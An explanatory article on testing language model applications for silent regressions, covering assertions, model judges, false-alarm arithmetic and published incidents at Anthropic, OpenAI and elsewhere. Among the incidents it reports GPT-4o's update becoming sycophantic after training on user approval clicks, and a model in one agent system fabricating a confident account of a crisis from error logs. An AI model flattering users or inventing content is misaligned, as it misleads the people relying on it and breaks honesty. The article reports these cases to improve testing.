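# Detecting silent behaviour regressions in language model applications with assertions and model judges

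## How language model applications get their behaviour and how it is tested

A language model application is a program that sends a user's words to a large language model (a system that generates text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude) and uses the text it returns. Companies use these applications to answer customers, pull data from invoices, search internal documents and write code. The company that builds the application usually rents access to a model rather than training one, and gets the behaviour it wants by writing instructions, supplying documents and adding ordinary code around the model.

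Software engineers have long used regression testing, which means rerunning a fixed set of inputs and checks (the test suite) after each change to see whether anything that used to work has stopped working. This is harder to apply to language model applications because their output is free text whose wording varies from run to run, and an application that has lost one of its behaviours still produces fluent, plausible answers.

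### A refund assistant and its parts

Suppose an online shop runs an assistant that handles refund requests. It has five rules, a rule being a behaviour that the application has to show:

1. Give no refunds on final-sale goods.
2. Give no refunds more than 30 days after purchase.
3. Ask for the order number first.
4. Pass claims above $500 to a person.
5. If two policy documents conflict, follow the one with the later effective date.

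The shop's document store holds the current policy, which has a 30-day limit, and a superseded one that allowed 60 days and was never removed. The assistant's instructions tell the model to apply the limit in the policy documents. They don't include the number 30, so the shop can change the limit without rewriting them, but this makes the second rule depend on the fifth.

*Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides an application into three layers, all of which the refund assistant has. The model is the core. The layer around it assembles the prompt, which is all the text the model receives: the system prompt (standing instructions sent with every request), the customer's message, the conversation so far, and any passages that a search component, the retriever, has found in the document store. The outer layer is conventional code that runs the chat window,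 parses the model's output and provides tools, which are functions that the program can run at the model's request, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) calls everything around the model the harness. The harness of OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose agent, has more than 196,000 lines of code.

The assistant's behaviour depends on several parts of the application. The fourth rule, for example, works only if the system prompt states it, the model follows it, and the code routes the conversation to a member of staff.

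### How a change removes a behaviour

A regression is a behaviour that held before a change but holds less often, or not at all, after it. A silent regression raises no error and fails no test. Any part of the application can cause one.

Developers change prompts often and document few of the changes. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 public code repositories and found that only 21.9% were mentioned in commit messages. An edit meant to improve a prompt can also worsen results on tasks the developer isn't checking. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added a set of generic rules to the prompts of Qwen 2.5, a small model running on a desktop computer. The number of passing cases rose from 4 to 22 out of 30 on a suite of data-extraction tasks, but fell from 26 to 9 out of 30 on a suite of questions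 about supplied documents. A team that ran only the extraction suite would have seen an improvement and missed the regression. The model was small and each case ran once, so the results are weak evidence of how often this happens with stronger models.

The model can change while the application's own files stay the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper interprets this as a sign of an unannounced change at the provider, though one failure on one day could also be ordinary variation. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) provides better evidence. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict on each prompt in all five runs of a day, but its verdict on one or two prompts was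 different the next day, even though the model name had not changed.

Documents are a third source of an application's behaviour. A retriever typically turns the question and each passage into lists of numbers and returns the passages whose numbers lie closest to the question's. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that when a shop changes "30 days" to "60 days" in a policy, both versions lie almost equally close to the question, so the retriever cannot distinguish the current one from the old one. The model may not do so either. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance in medicine, law, software or platform policy had reversed. A single outdated document, with no instruction to trust it, overturned 30% of the answers that a Llama model had got right unaided and 37% of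 those that a Qwen model had. In a further test on 50 of these reversals, telling the models the date of the question changed their answers only modestly. When the prompt stated when the old guidance stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the right answer in all 50 cases and the larger Llama model in at least 47.

The result makes it plausible that an explicit line about which document governs helps, and that effective dates printed on the policies would be a poor substitute. It is not an exact test of the refund assistant's fifth rule, because those models could already answer correctly without being given the information, whereas no model can do that for a particular shop's refund limit. The fifth rule also leaves the model to compare the dates itself.

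An application's behaviour also depends on the code around the model. Ma and colleagues note that a formatting error in this code can produce a malformed prompt, and therefore a bad answer, without causing a crash. In the refund assistant, a programmer who trims long prompts to save money might cut off the last retrieved passage, which on some requests will be the current policy. Existing tests often miss this kind of code. Xiong and colleagues measured ten widely used agents and found that developers' tests ran, on average, only 44% of the lines of code that depend on model output, with a range of 5% to 93%.

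### Why comparison with an earlier answer fails

A language model application can give different answers to the same input even when nothing has changed. Saving its answers before a change and comparing them with the answers afterwards is therefore not a reliable way to detect regressions, although it works well for most software.

A model writes by scoring every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and choosing one. Applications commonly let the model choose at random among high-scoring tokens, so some variation in its output is deliberate. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the top-scoring token, which should make the output repeatable. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines sent a large Qwen model the same request 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different answers. The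 most common answer appeared 78 times, so a test that expected that exact answer would have failed about 92% of the time.

The cause is that computers round when they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. The resulting differences are tiny and change the chosen token only where two tokens are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared 32,640 steps of a small model run alone and in a batch of 32. The chosen token differed at 62 steps, all among the 4.3% with the narrowest gap between the top two scores. A single different token can change the rest of the answer, because every later token depends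 on it. In the Thinking Machines experiment, all 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 placed the physicist Richard Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

Whoever runs the server can remove this source of variation, with some loss of speed, but customers of a commercial model cannot. Suzuki sent 70 identical requests, five times a day on two days, to 14 commercial deployments of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, asking whether documents about a medical device met a stated requirement. Every deployment returned differing output for at least one request, and in 12 of the 14 the verdict changed at least once, for instance from "Satisfied" to "Not satisfied". Consumer products that use retrieval vary too. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) found, across 60,000 responses from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, that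 two answers to the same question put a different item first 32% of the time.

Exact comparison would not work even if the model always gave the same answer to the same input. Any edit to the prompt, even a harmless one, changes the input and therefore the wording of the answers. Testers need to check whether the new answers still follow the rules. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a frozen test suite whenever the model, the prompt templates or the retrieval ranking changes, or the documents change substantially, and looking for broken constraints instead of changed text.

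### Assertions and judges

Many developers test their applications by reading the outputs. *Testing the Untestable?* (2025) gathers many accounts of people trying prompts by hand and deciding whether the results look right. Teams that automate this work mainly use assertions and model judges.

An assertion is a check that ordinary code makes on an output. (Some testing guides use the word for any check at all, including those that a model carries out; the narrower sense keeps the two instruments apart.) Assertions are cheap and fast, and they give the same verdict every time on the same text. Three types are common:

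- A *contains* check looks for a fixed phrase. For the third rule, the code might require the assistant's opening reply to include "order number".
- A *pattern match* looks for any text of a given shape, usually written as a regular expression. The pattern `30[- ]day` accepts both "30 days" and "30-day", though it misses "thirty days" and "a month".
- A *format check* tests structure. If the assistant has to return its decision as JSON, a text format with named fields, the code confirms that the text parses and that the "decision" field holds "approve", "refuse" or "escalate".

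Code can also inspect what an application did. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a sample test for a support agent requires the agent to call the refund tool with an amount of at most $100, regardless of what it told the customer. The refund assistant could have a similar check with a $500 limit.

Testers usually use a judge, a language model that grades another model's output, because matching phrases and patterns doesn't work when a good answer can take thousands of forms. The tester writes a grading prompt, the program inserts the output, and the judge returns a verdict, often with a score and a sentence of explanation. *LLM as a Judge*, a guide from the widely used testing tool Promptfoo, covers several kinds of judge, three of which matter most here.

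- A *rubric* judge applies a written criterion, such as "Pass only if the reply asks for the order number before it discusses whether the customer qualifies."
- A *reference* judge compares the output with a reference answer, a known good answer that the tester supplies. For a customer who bought a coat 45 days ago, the reference might be "No refund, because the limit is 30 days", and any paraphrase of it should pass.
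- A *grounding* judge receives the retrieved documents and decides whether they support the claims in the output. Given the current policy and the reply "You have 30 days from purchase", it should pass the reply.

An answer is grounded if the documents that the application retrieved support it, even if those documents are wrong, outdated or incomplete. It is correct if it is true and consistent with the rules in force, whatever the application retrieved. Commey notes that an answer can have either property without the other. For example, if the assistant tells the owner of the 45-day-old coat that the limit is 60 days, the answer is grounded in the superseded policy but incorrect.

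A judge receives only the material that the tester supplies. The standard template in Promptfoo's guide includes the question, the output and the rubric, and the tester has to add anything else. An output-only judge receives the answer, and perhaps the question, but not the rules or documents that the answer had to follow. If it is asked whether a reply about refunds is "helpful and accurate", it can assess the tone and internal logic but cannot look up the shop's refund limit.

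### Two ways for a check to be wrong

A false pass occurs when a check accepts an output that breaks the rule, and a false alarm when it rejects an acceptable one. The contains check for "order number" can go wrong in both ways on the assistant's opening reply:

| | Reply keeps the rule | Reply breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Check accepts** | Right verdict: "What is your order number?" | False pass: "No order number needed, your refund is approved." |
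| **Check rejects** | False alarm: "Please send the number printed on your order confirmation." | Right verdict: "Your refund is approved." |

Somebody eventually investigates a false alarm because the test fails, but nobody has a reason to investigate a false pass. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. A researcher at Anthropic then found faults including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". With the faults repaired and a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

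### The deleted line

An engineer at the shop then shortens the system prompt to make each request cheaper, and deletes the fifth rule, which looks redundant because the shop has only one policy in force. The assistant still starts, asks for order numbers and writes polite, well-formed replies, but some of those replies now offer a refund on day 45.

Most test cases could not reveal this, however good the check is. A rule-relevant case is an input for which following the rule changes the right answer. Both policies allow a refund 10 days after purchase, and neither does after 70 days. They disagree only from day 31 to day 60, and even then both refuse refunds on final-sale goods and send claims above $500 to a person. Outside that window, the fifth rule matters mainly when a customer asks how long the limit is. Fifty rewordings of a request made on day 10 add nothing to the test, which is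 why Microsoft's *Build a prompt set and assertions for an eval* counts rewordings as a single prompt and conflicting sources as a new scenario.

If the engineer had deleted the line on purpose to test whether the suite would detect the change, the deletion would be a planted fault. An ablation removes one part, such as one line of a prompt, to measure how much the behaviour depends on it. The shop's engineer intended neither and has only the suite to rely on. If the suite includes a customer on day 45, which checks would detect the change: a search for "30 days", a judge given only the reply, or a judge given both policies?

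## Regressions in deployed products that tests did not catch

Failures much like the shop's deleted line have also happened in products with millions of users. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published accounts of changes that passed their tests but made a product worse. In each case, users helped expose the fault.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, in which a Claude model reads a programmer's files, runs tools and edits code over many turns. In early March 2026, users began complaining that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in late April, explained that three separate changes to the code and instructions around the model had each made Claude Code worse, while the servers that run the models were working normally.

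On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting that governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At the high setting the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, and the company judged this a good trade. Users disagreed, and Anthropic tried making the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default. On April 7 the company went back to high. The tests had detected the loss in capability, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind it.

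The bug that shipped on March 26 was a silent regression in Claude Code. The program normally includes the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation it sends at each turn, so that the model can see why it made its previous edits. Anthropic's servers cache a recently used conversation to avoid reprocessing it at each turn, but drop it after a period of inactivity. Engineers decided that when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the program would delete the old reasoning once, since the servers had to reprocess the whole conversation anyway. Instead, their code deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

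This change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. To expose the bug, a test had to leave a session idle for an hour, or simulate that, and then continue it for several turns. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the version that customers had. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10, 15 days after the release.

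Anthropic described these stale sessions as a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, the developer Simon Willison (2026) counted 11 stale sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in stale sessions than in new ones. One user's habits prove little about the average user, but a team that thinks a pattern of use is rare is unlikely to write many tests for it.

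Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change, with access to the related code repositories. The reviewer found the bug when running Opus 4.7 but not when running Opus 4.6. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, which the company already knew about, and Anthropic did not report how often the reviewer flags harmless changes.

The last of the three faults was an instruction in Claude Code's system prompt. Anthropic added it when releasing Opus 4.7 on April 16 because the model tends to write at length. The instruction told the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to keep final responses within 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. While investigating the complaints, engineers ran line-by-line ablations on the system prompt using a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation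 showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

This is the published case closest to the refund assistant's. A one-line edit, meant to make the product more economical by shortening its replies, also lowered the quality of its code. The new prompt would have passed an assertion that counted words, because the replies were supposed to be shorter. Anthropic attributes the harm to the line in combination with other prompt changes, so adding only that line to the older prompt and testing it might not have revealed the problem.

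The 3% figure is weak evidence on its own. Anthropic did not publish the number of tasks or repeat runs behind it, and a gap that small can arise by chance. But the drop appeared with both models, which makes chance less likely, and the line was easy to remove, so taking it out was sensible even if the company could not be sure.

### Claude's servers, August and September 2025

Anthropic had a similar problem the summer before. Its report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, describes bugs in the servers that run Claude, so they affected applications that other companies had built on the model. Those companies had changed nothing themselves and could not see what had changed.

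- From August 5 a routing error sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made it worse, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16%. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Some fared much worse, because a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server.
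- From August 25 to September 2 a misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that had no business in the answer. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, or an obvious syntax error in generated code.
- In late August engineers rewrote the code that selects tokens and removed a workaround from December 2024, believing that they had fixed the problem it was there for. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug, which sometimes discarded the most probable token. Anthropic rolled the change back for its Haiku 3.5 model on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12.

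Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, its engineers made spot checks, and a small "canary" group of users received the change first. None of this caught the bugs. Anthropic attributes this partly to Claude often recovering from isolated mistakes, which a benchmark that scores only the final result will not register. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary enough from run to run to hide a modest decline. Its privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made complaints hard to reproduce.

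The rarity of the misrouting must also have contributed. When 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, a suite of 100 test requests will have fewer than one misrouted on average, and only if the tests use the same routing as customers' traffic. Anthropic said in the postmortem that it would start running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

Users were complaining in early August, but the company did not open an investigation until late August. It did not at first connect the surge of complaints on August 29 with that day's load-balancing change. It deployed the routing fix on September 4, 30 days after the error began.

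Anthropic's remedies after the fault included a test for unexpected characters in the output. This is one of the simplest kinds of assertion, and it should work well against stray Thai in English answers.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous model on Monday.

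In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. In the last stage of training, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also combined several other candidate improvements, including ones to memory and the freshness of the model's data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

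OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. Its A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's, also looked good. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these few testers' concerns against the good test results and released the update.

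No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. The shop is in the same position if it has a fifth rule but no test case with a customer on day 45.

The A/B tests were also weak because they counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among other signals, and the update had trained the model partly on those same clicks. A model trained to earn approval should do well on a test that measures approval, even if it has become worse in other ways. Testing with more users would have made the result more precise but no more informative about sycophancy. OpenAI concedes that the tests lacked the right signals.

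OpenAI says that it will give more weight to such judgments from testers. It does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so readers cannot tell how reliably their unease indicates a bad update, or whether the company should have trusted it in this case.

### Complaints as a detector

User complaints have the same problem, since a popular product receives them every day whether or not anything has changed. In both of Anthropic's cases, the company had trouble distinguishing the early reports from the usual variation in feedback.

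Complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose after the company released a new model for it in September 2025, although neither OpenAI's own use nor its main product metrics showed a decline. A dedicated team spent a week proposing causes and testing them one by one, while the company triaged more than 100 reports a day. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports that the team found several small faults but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Long sessions lost accuracy each time the program summarised the conversation to free up space, and more sessions were doing this over time. A bug in token selection, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, made the model switch languages mid-sentence. The team also ran evaluations on two months of prompt changes and concluded that none had contributed.

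That last conclusion is only as reliable as the evaluations behind it. Six months later, Anthropic's length limit also passed weeks of evaluations but failed on a broader set.

OpenAI's Codex investigation missed at least one regression. According to John Zachary Fitch, a user, a release on October 1, 2025 stopped Codex from passing on the settings that tell other programs where to find their shared libraries. The tools that Codex launched often picked up different libraries and became drastically slower instead of failing. The investigation ended on October 31 with the fault still in place. Fitch reported the cause, with a reproduction and measurements, on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day, 100 days after the faulty release.

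*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that people catch an unusually large share of these faults. It uses incident records from June 2020 to February 2024 to compare generative AI services at Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for business customers, with the company's other cloud services. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents and 13.7% of the others. False alarms made up 11.0% of the incidents raised by the generative AI services' monitors, compared with 3.8% for the other services.

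Most of these incidents were conspicuous, such as slow responses and failed deployments. But in 14.5% of the severe incidents that the researchers studied in depth, the service returned an answer without any error even though the answer was bad or a content filter had malfunctioned. Chen and colleagues note that users often report incidents of this type. The immaturity of the AI services probably explains some of the difference between the two groups, because 45.9% of these services were still in development or preview and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other software. The data are also nearly three years old.

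### One agent system and its 22 silent failures

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives the most detailed record of how such faults stay hidden, though in a much smaller system. The system is a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs, including daily digests and reviews, and sends the results to its owner's phone. It had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automatic checks on its configuration and behaviour. Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, it had 22 incidents in which something was failing while every automatic indicator showed normal operation. Wu calls these silent failures, a broader term than silent regressions because some of the jobs had never worked.

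Wu classified the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

| Class | How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment quirk | The code is right, but the computer it runs on behaves unexpectedly | 1, plus 6 lesser events | A text-processing tool halted on malformed characters and kept a monitoring script down for 7 days |
| Wrong design assumption | The code relies on a layout or format that does not hold in production | 4 | A parser expected the model's lines in a fixed order, so one omitted line shifted every later field |
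| Swallowed error | One layer discards the error or strips out its cause | 5 | 67 checks ran empty code, and so passed, for months |
| Fabrication | A model, or a fallback script, turns the error into plausible content | 4 | A digest described a platform crisis that never happened |
| Missed step or blind instrument | Nobody completes a deployment step, or the diagnostic tool itself fails | 8 | Backups failed for 60 days while the operating system also blocked the tools used to investigate |

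The fabricated crisis began with one malformed character in a web page, which cut short a request to the model. The server replied with an error message. A logging function wrote that message to the channel the next program read as data, so the saved notes filled with lines like "HTTP Error 400". A second model, asked to find themes across the notes, wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system delivered it as a routine digest. A format check would have passed the digest. A grounding judge given the same polluted notes might also have passed it, since the notes did contain evidence of errors.

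Wrong design assumptions are especially hard for tests to catch, because the tests may rest on the same assumptions. In one incident, a component looked for a file in three places, but the production system kept it somewhere else, so the component ran without its filter for five days. Its unit tests passed throughout because their author had laid out the test files according to the same mistaken assumption.

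A person reading the assistant's output found roughly 70% of the failures, often by getting the impression that something was wrong, such as a digest that looked shallow. Unit tests found almost none, though Wu points out that this is partly true by construction, since a fault that the tests caught would never have become a silent failure. The 70% figure may be high partly because the operator was unusually attentive and set aside half an hour a week to read the output as a user would.

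Wu also checked whether the automatic checks in place before each of the first 15 incidents could have caught it. None could, although in 2 cases they would have given partial warning. In 12 cases, no check covered that kind of fault. In 13 of the 15 cases, the checks added afterwards would block at least half of the faults in the same class. Anthropic's test for stray characters fits this pattern. Automatic checks are good at stopping known faults from returning but protect much less against new ones.

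A model judge could in principle take over some of the reading. Wu added a model to review the previous day's output, and it found real regressions, including a fabrication. It also wrongly reported that a complete message was truncated, because of a fault in how its input was sampled.

Wu built and runs the system, and Claude helped to develop it, write the incident reports and draft the paper. No independent reader checked the classification, although others could, because the incident reports are public. The proportions describe only one system over eight weeks.

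### The missing denominator

None of these accounts gives a detection rate, the share of harmful changes that the tests catch. Calculating one would require knowing how many harmful changes the tests stopped before release and how many reached users unnoticed. Incident reports cover only the faults that got past the tests and that someone later found.

The number of incidents a company reports doesn't show what share of harmful changes its tests catch. If one company makes 300 harmful changes in a year and its tests stop 297, while another makes 6 and its tests stop 3, both have three incidents. Their published accounts could look identical, although the first company's tests catch 99% of harmful changes and the second's catch half. The Microsoft study has a comparison group, which the others lack, but it too counts only the incidents that a person or a monitor detected.

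Anthropic and OpenAI also wrote these accounts themselves. They chose which incidents to describe and how, and both had reason to reassure customers. Outsiders can do little to check whether a drop was really 3% or whether stale sessions were really rare. Much of what the companies admit is unflattering, which is some reason to believe it. The accounts show that regressions of this kind happen to well-resourced teams with extensive tests, and how they happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

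### How developers test their prompts

Most applications have far less testing than Claude Code or ChatGPT. In the study of public code repositories, Tafreshipour and colleagues looked at 101 projects whose commit messages documented a prompt change and tried to run the prompt before and after it. Only seven projects had the test cases or example inputs needed to do this. The output changed as the developer intended in four of them, did not change in two, and changed in an unintended way in one. Seven projects are too few to estimate how often prompt edits go wrong. The more informative result is that the other 94 could not be checked, although commercial teams may well test more than open-source ones.

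Of the 569 edits to prompt instructions and constraints in the same data, 51.1% added an instruction or constraint, 35.7% modified one and 13.2% (about 75 edits) removed one, as the shop's did. An edit can also make a prompt contradict itself. One developer changed an instruction to generate code in chunks of 400 lines to 150, but did not update a later request for the next 400. Tafreshipour and colleagues confirmed 15 such contradictions among the 1,262 changes.

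Adding an instruction to a prompt can make a model less likely to follow the existing ones. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Prompts Are Programs Too!*, interviewed 20 developers who build software around prompts, and eight of them described regressions. A common cause was adding several requirements at once, which made the model stop following some of the old ones; one developer said that earlier instructions would "deactivate". Another reported that a minor change of model version broke almost everything and forced the team to rewrite many prompts. A third found that two changes worked well separately but produced a terrible experience together, as happened on a larger scale with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Liang and colleagues expect prompts to become less fragile as models improve.

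Thirteen of the 20 judged outputs by reading them. One said they checked three or four examples by hand, and 50 to 100 cases once a proper evaluation was in place. Another saved money by holding back small prompt changes and evaluating them together with later ones, which makes it harder to tell which change caused a regression. Six used a model to score qualities such as safety, and one of them estimated that the judge had scored wrongly in about one in ten failed tests.

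### When most of a judge's alarms are false

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 judges that MagicSchool, a company selling AI tools for teachers and pupils, runs on test cases and samples of real traffic. Each judge looks for one kind of failure, such as a factual error, excessive praise or a reply that breaks off midway, and returns a pass or a fail. For some judges, one failure in ten would be an excellent result. Analysts review the failures and decide whether the product needs to change.

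Over six months the company's judges made 2.5 million evaluations and returned 140,000 failures. The team had a second model re-examine every failure, and it did not corroborate 94% of them. Disagreement between two models doesn't show which is right, but the team also used fixed rules and human assessment to check 4,002 flags that the judges had raised on a benchmark of 2,482 invented conversations, and found that only 24 (0.6%) were real.

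Judges don't have to be especially bad for this to happen. Suppose that 0.1% of an application's outputs are bad, and that a judge catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. Of 100,000 outputs:

- 100 are bad, and the judge flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 are good, and the judge flags 999 of them.

The judge raises 1,089 flags, of which 90 are real, or about 8%. An analyst has to read roughly twelve to find one genuine failure. In general, if *p* is the share of outputs that are bad, *d* the share of bad outputs that the judge catches and *f* the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are real is

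*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If the judge caught every bad output, the share of flagged outputs that are actually bad would rise only to 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate on good outputs from 1% to 0.1% instead would raise it to 47%.

To reduce false alarms, MagicSchool rewrote rubrics so that judgment calls would pass and chose a judge model separately for each kind of failure. Most judges also raised a flag only if several runs of the same model, up to five, all returned a fail. On the same benchmark, the number of flags dropped from 4,002 to 88, of which 43 were real failures, more than the old set-up had found. The new set-up also caught all 570 blatant failures that the team had written as a safeguard.

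These figures are somewhat optimistic because the team adjusted the judges using the same benchmark it used to measure them. The team also did not measure how many moderate failures the stricter procedure now misses. Requiring unanimity makes a judge more likely to miss real failures. A judge that catches a subtle failure 90% of the time would catch it in all three runs only 73% of the time if the runs were independent. In practice they are not, because wording that misleads a model once will often mislead it again. This dependence also limits how many false alarms repetition can remove.

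The judge itself can also change. When a vendor upgraded the model behind MagicSchool's factual-accuracy judge, the pass rate dropped from 97% to 11% in a day, and the team spent time establishing that the product had not become worse. An upgrade that made the judge more lenient would have been more dangerous, because the judge would have passed bad outputs instead of raising false alarms.

MagicSchool could not automate detection of the failures most relevant to the refund assistant. Five other judges broadly checked whether a response followed instructions, most of them by comparing it with all the instructions active in the conversation. Even their best versions flagged between 2.2% and 20.7% of the benchmark, compared with a median of 0.04% for the 21 deployed judges. Rohlfs and colleagues concluded that it would be more productive to decide which instructions matter most and build a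 separate judge for each. For the shop, that would mean a judge that checks only the refund limit.

A much larger share of such a judge's flags would be correct in a test suite than in production. The 8% figure depends on failures being rare, as they are in ordinary traffic, where few customers write on day 45, but a tester can choose the inputs. Suppose that every case in the suite is a customer between day 31 and day 60, and that without the fifth rule the assistant offers a wrongful refund in 30% of them. With the same 90% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate, about 97% of the judge's flags would then be correct.

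## What a finite set of tests can detect, and how to tell a loss from chance

The shop's suite may still pass after the fifth rule is gone, because few of its cases depend on that rule. A short calculation gives the probability of this. If some cases fail, the tester still has to work out whether the assistant has got worse, because its answers vary from run to run even when nothing has changed.

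### The chance of missing a lost rule

Suppose the shop builds its suite by drawing customer requests at random from its records. For a single case to expose the lost rule, three things have to happen:

- The case is rule-relevant, which is true of a share *p* of requests.
- The assistant breaks the rule on it, which it now does on a share *q* of rule-relevant cases.
- The check catches the violation, which it does for a share *s* of violations.

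The chance of all three is *pqs*, so a case passes with probability 1 − *pqs*. If the *n* cases are independent, they all pass with probability

(1 − *pqs*)ⁿ.

If a rule applies to 2% of requests and the assistant breaks it on 40% of those, a suite of 200 random cases will pass 20% of the time even with a perfect check. If the check catches only half of the violations, the suite will pass 45% of the time, and bringing that down to 5% would take about 750 random cases.

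Writing cases for the rule is far more efficient. If every case is a customer who asks for a refund between day 31 and day 60, *p* rises from 2% to 100%, and 20 cases do better than 1,000 random ones:

| Suite | Chance of missing the loss, perfect check | Chance of missing the loss, check that catches half |
|---|---|---|
| 200 random requests | 20% | 45% |
| 1,000 random requests | 0.03% | 1.8% |
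| 20 cases written for the rule | 0.004% | 1.2% |

The formula averages over all the suites the shop might have drawn, but the shop has only one and reruns it at every release. A random suite of 200 contains four rule-relevant cases on average. About 2% of such suites contain none and can never detect the loss, however often the shop runs them. If the suite has *k* rule-relevant cases, the chance of a miss is (1 − *qs*)ᵏ. With four cases, this is 13% for the perfect check and 41% for the weaker one. Counting the relevant cases for each rule is therefore more informative than counting the cases in the suite.

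The calculation also depends on the cases being independent. Twenty requests that differ only in the customer's name may behave almost like one request, in which case the chance of a miss with a perfect check is closer to 60% than to 0.004%.

The shop can estimate *p* from its records and *s* by trying the check on known violations, but nobody knows *q* before the rule is lost. A partial loss is harder to detect. If the assistant breaks the rule on only 10% of relevant cases, the 20 written cases with the weaker check miss the loss 36% of the time.

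### Changes that no test on outputs can detect

A better judge raises *s*, but the benefit is limited. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound that applies to every check on outputs, from a regular expression to the most capable judge.

The output shift measures how much a change affects the assistant's answers to one input. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new versions assign to any set of possible outputs, which statisticians call the total variation distance. If the old assistant never offers the day-45 customer a refund, the new one does so 40% of the time, and nothing else about the answers differs, the shift on that input is 0.4. If the two versions have identical output probabilities, the shift is 0. Let ε be the average shift over the tested inputs.

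A good procedure for detecting changes is more likely to declare a change when the application has changed than when it hasn't. For any procedure that examines *N* outputs, the gap between these two probabilities can't exceed *N*ε.

The proof uses the fact that such distances at most add up over independent samples. We can see this by imagining the two versions running side by side, with their random choices matched so that the outputs agree as often as possible. The outputs then differ with probability ε on each sample, so the chance of any difference over *N* samples is at most *N*ε. When all the outputs match, any procedure must return the same verdict for both versions.

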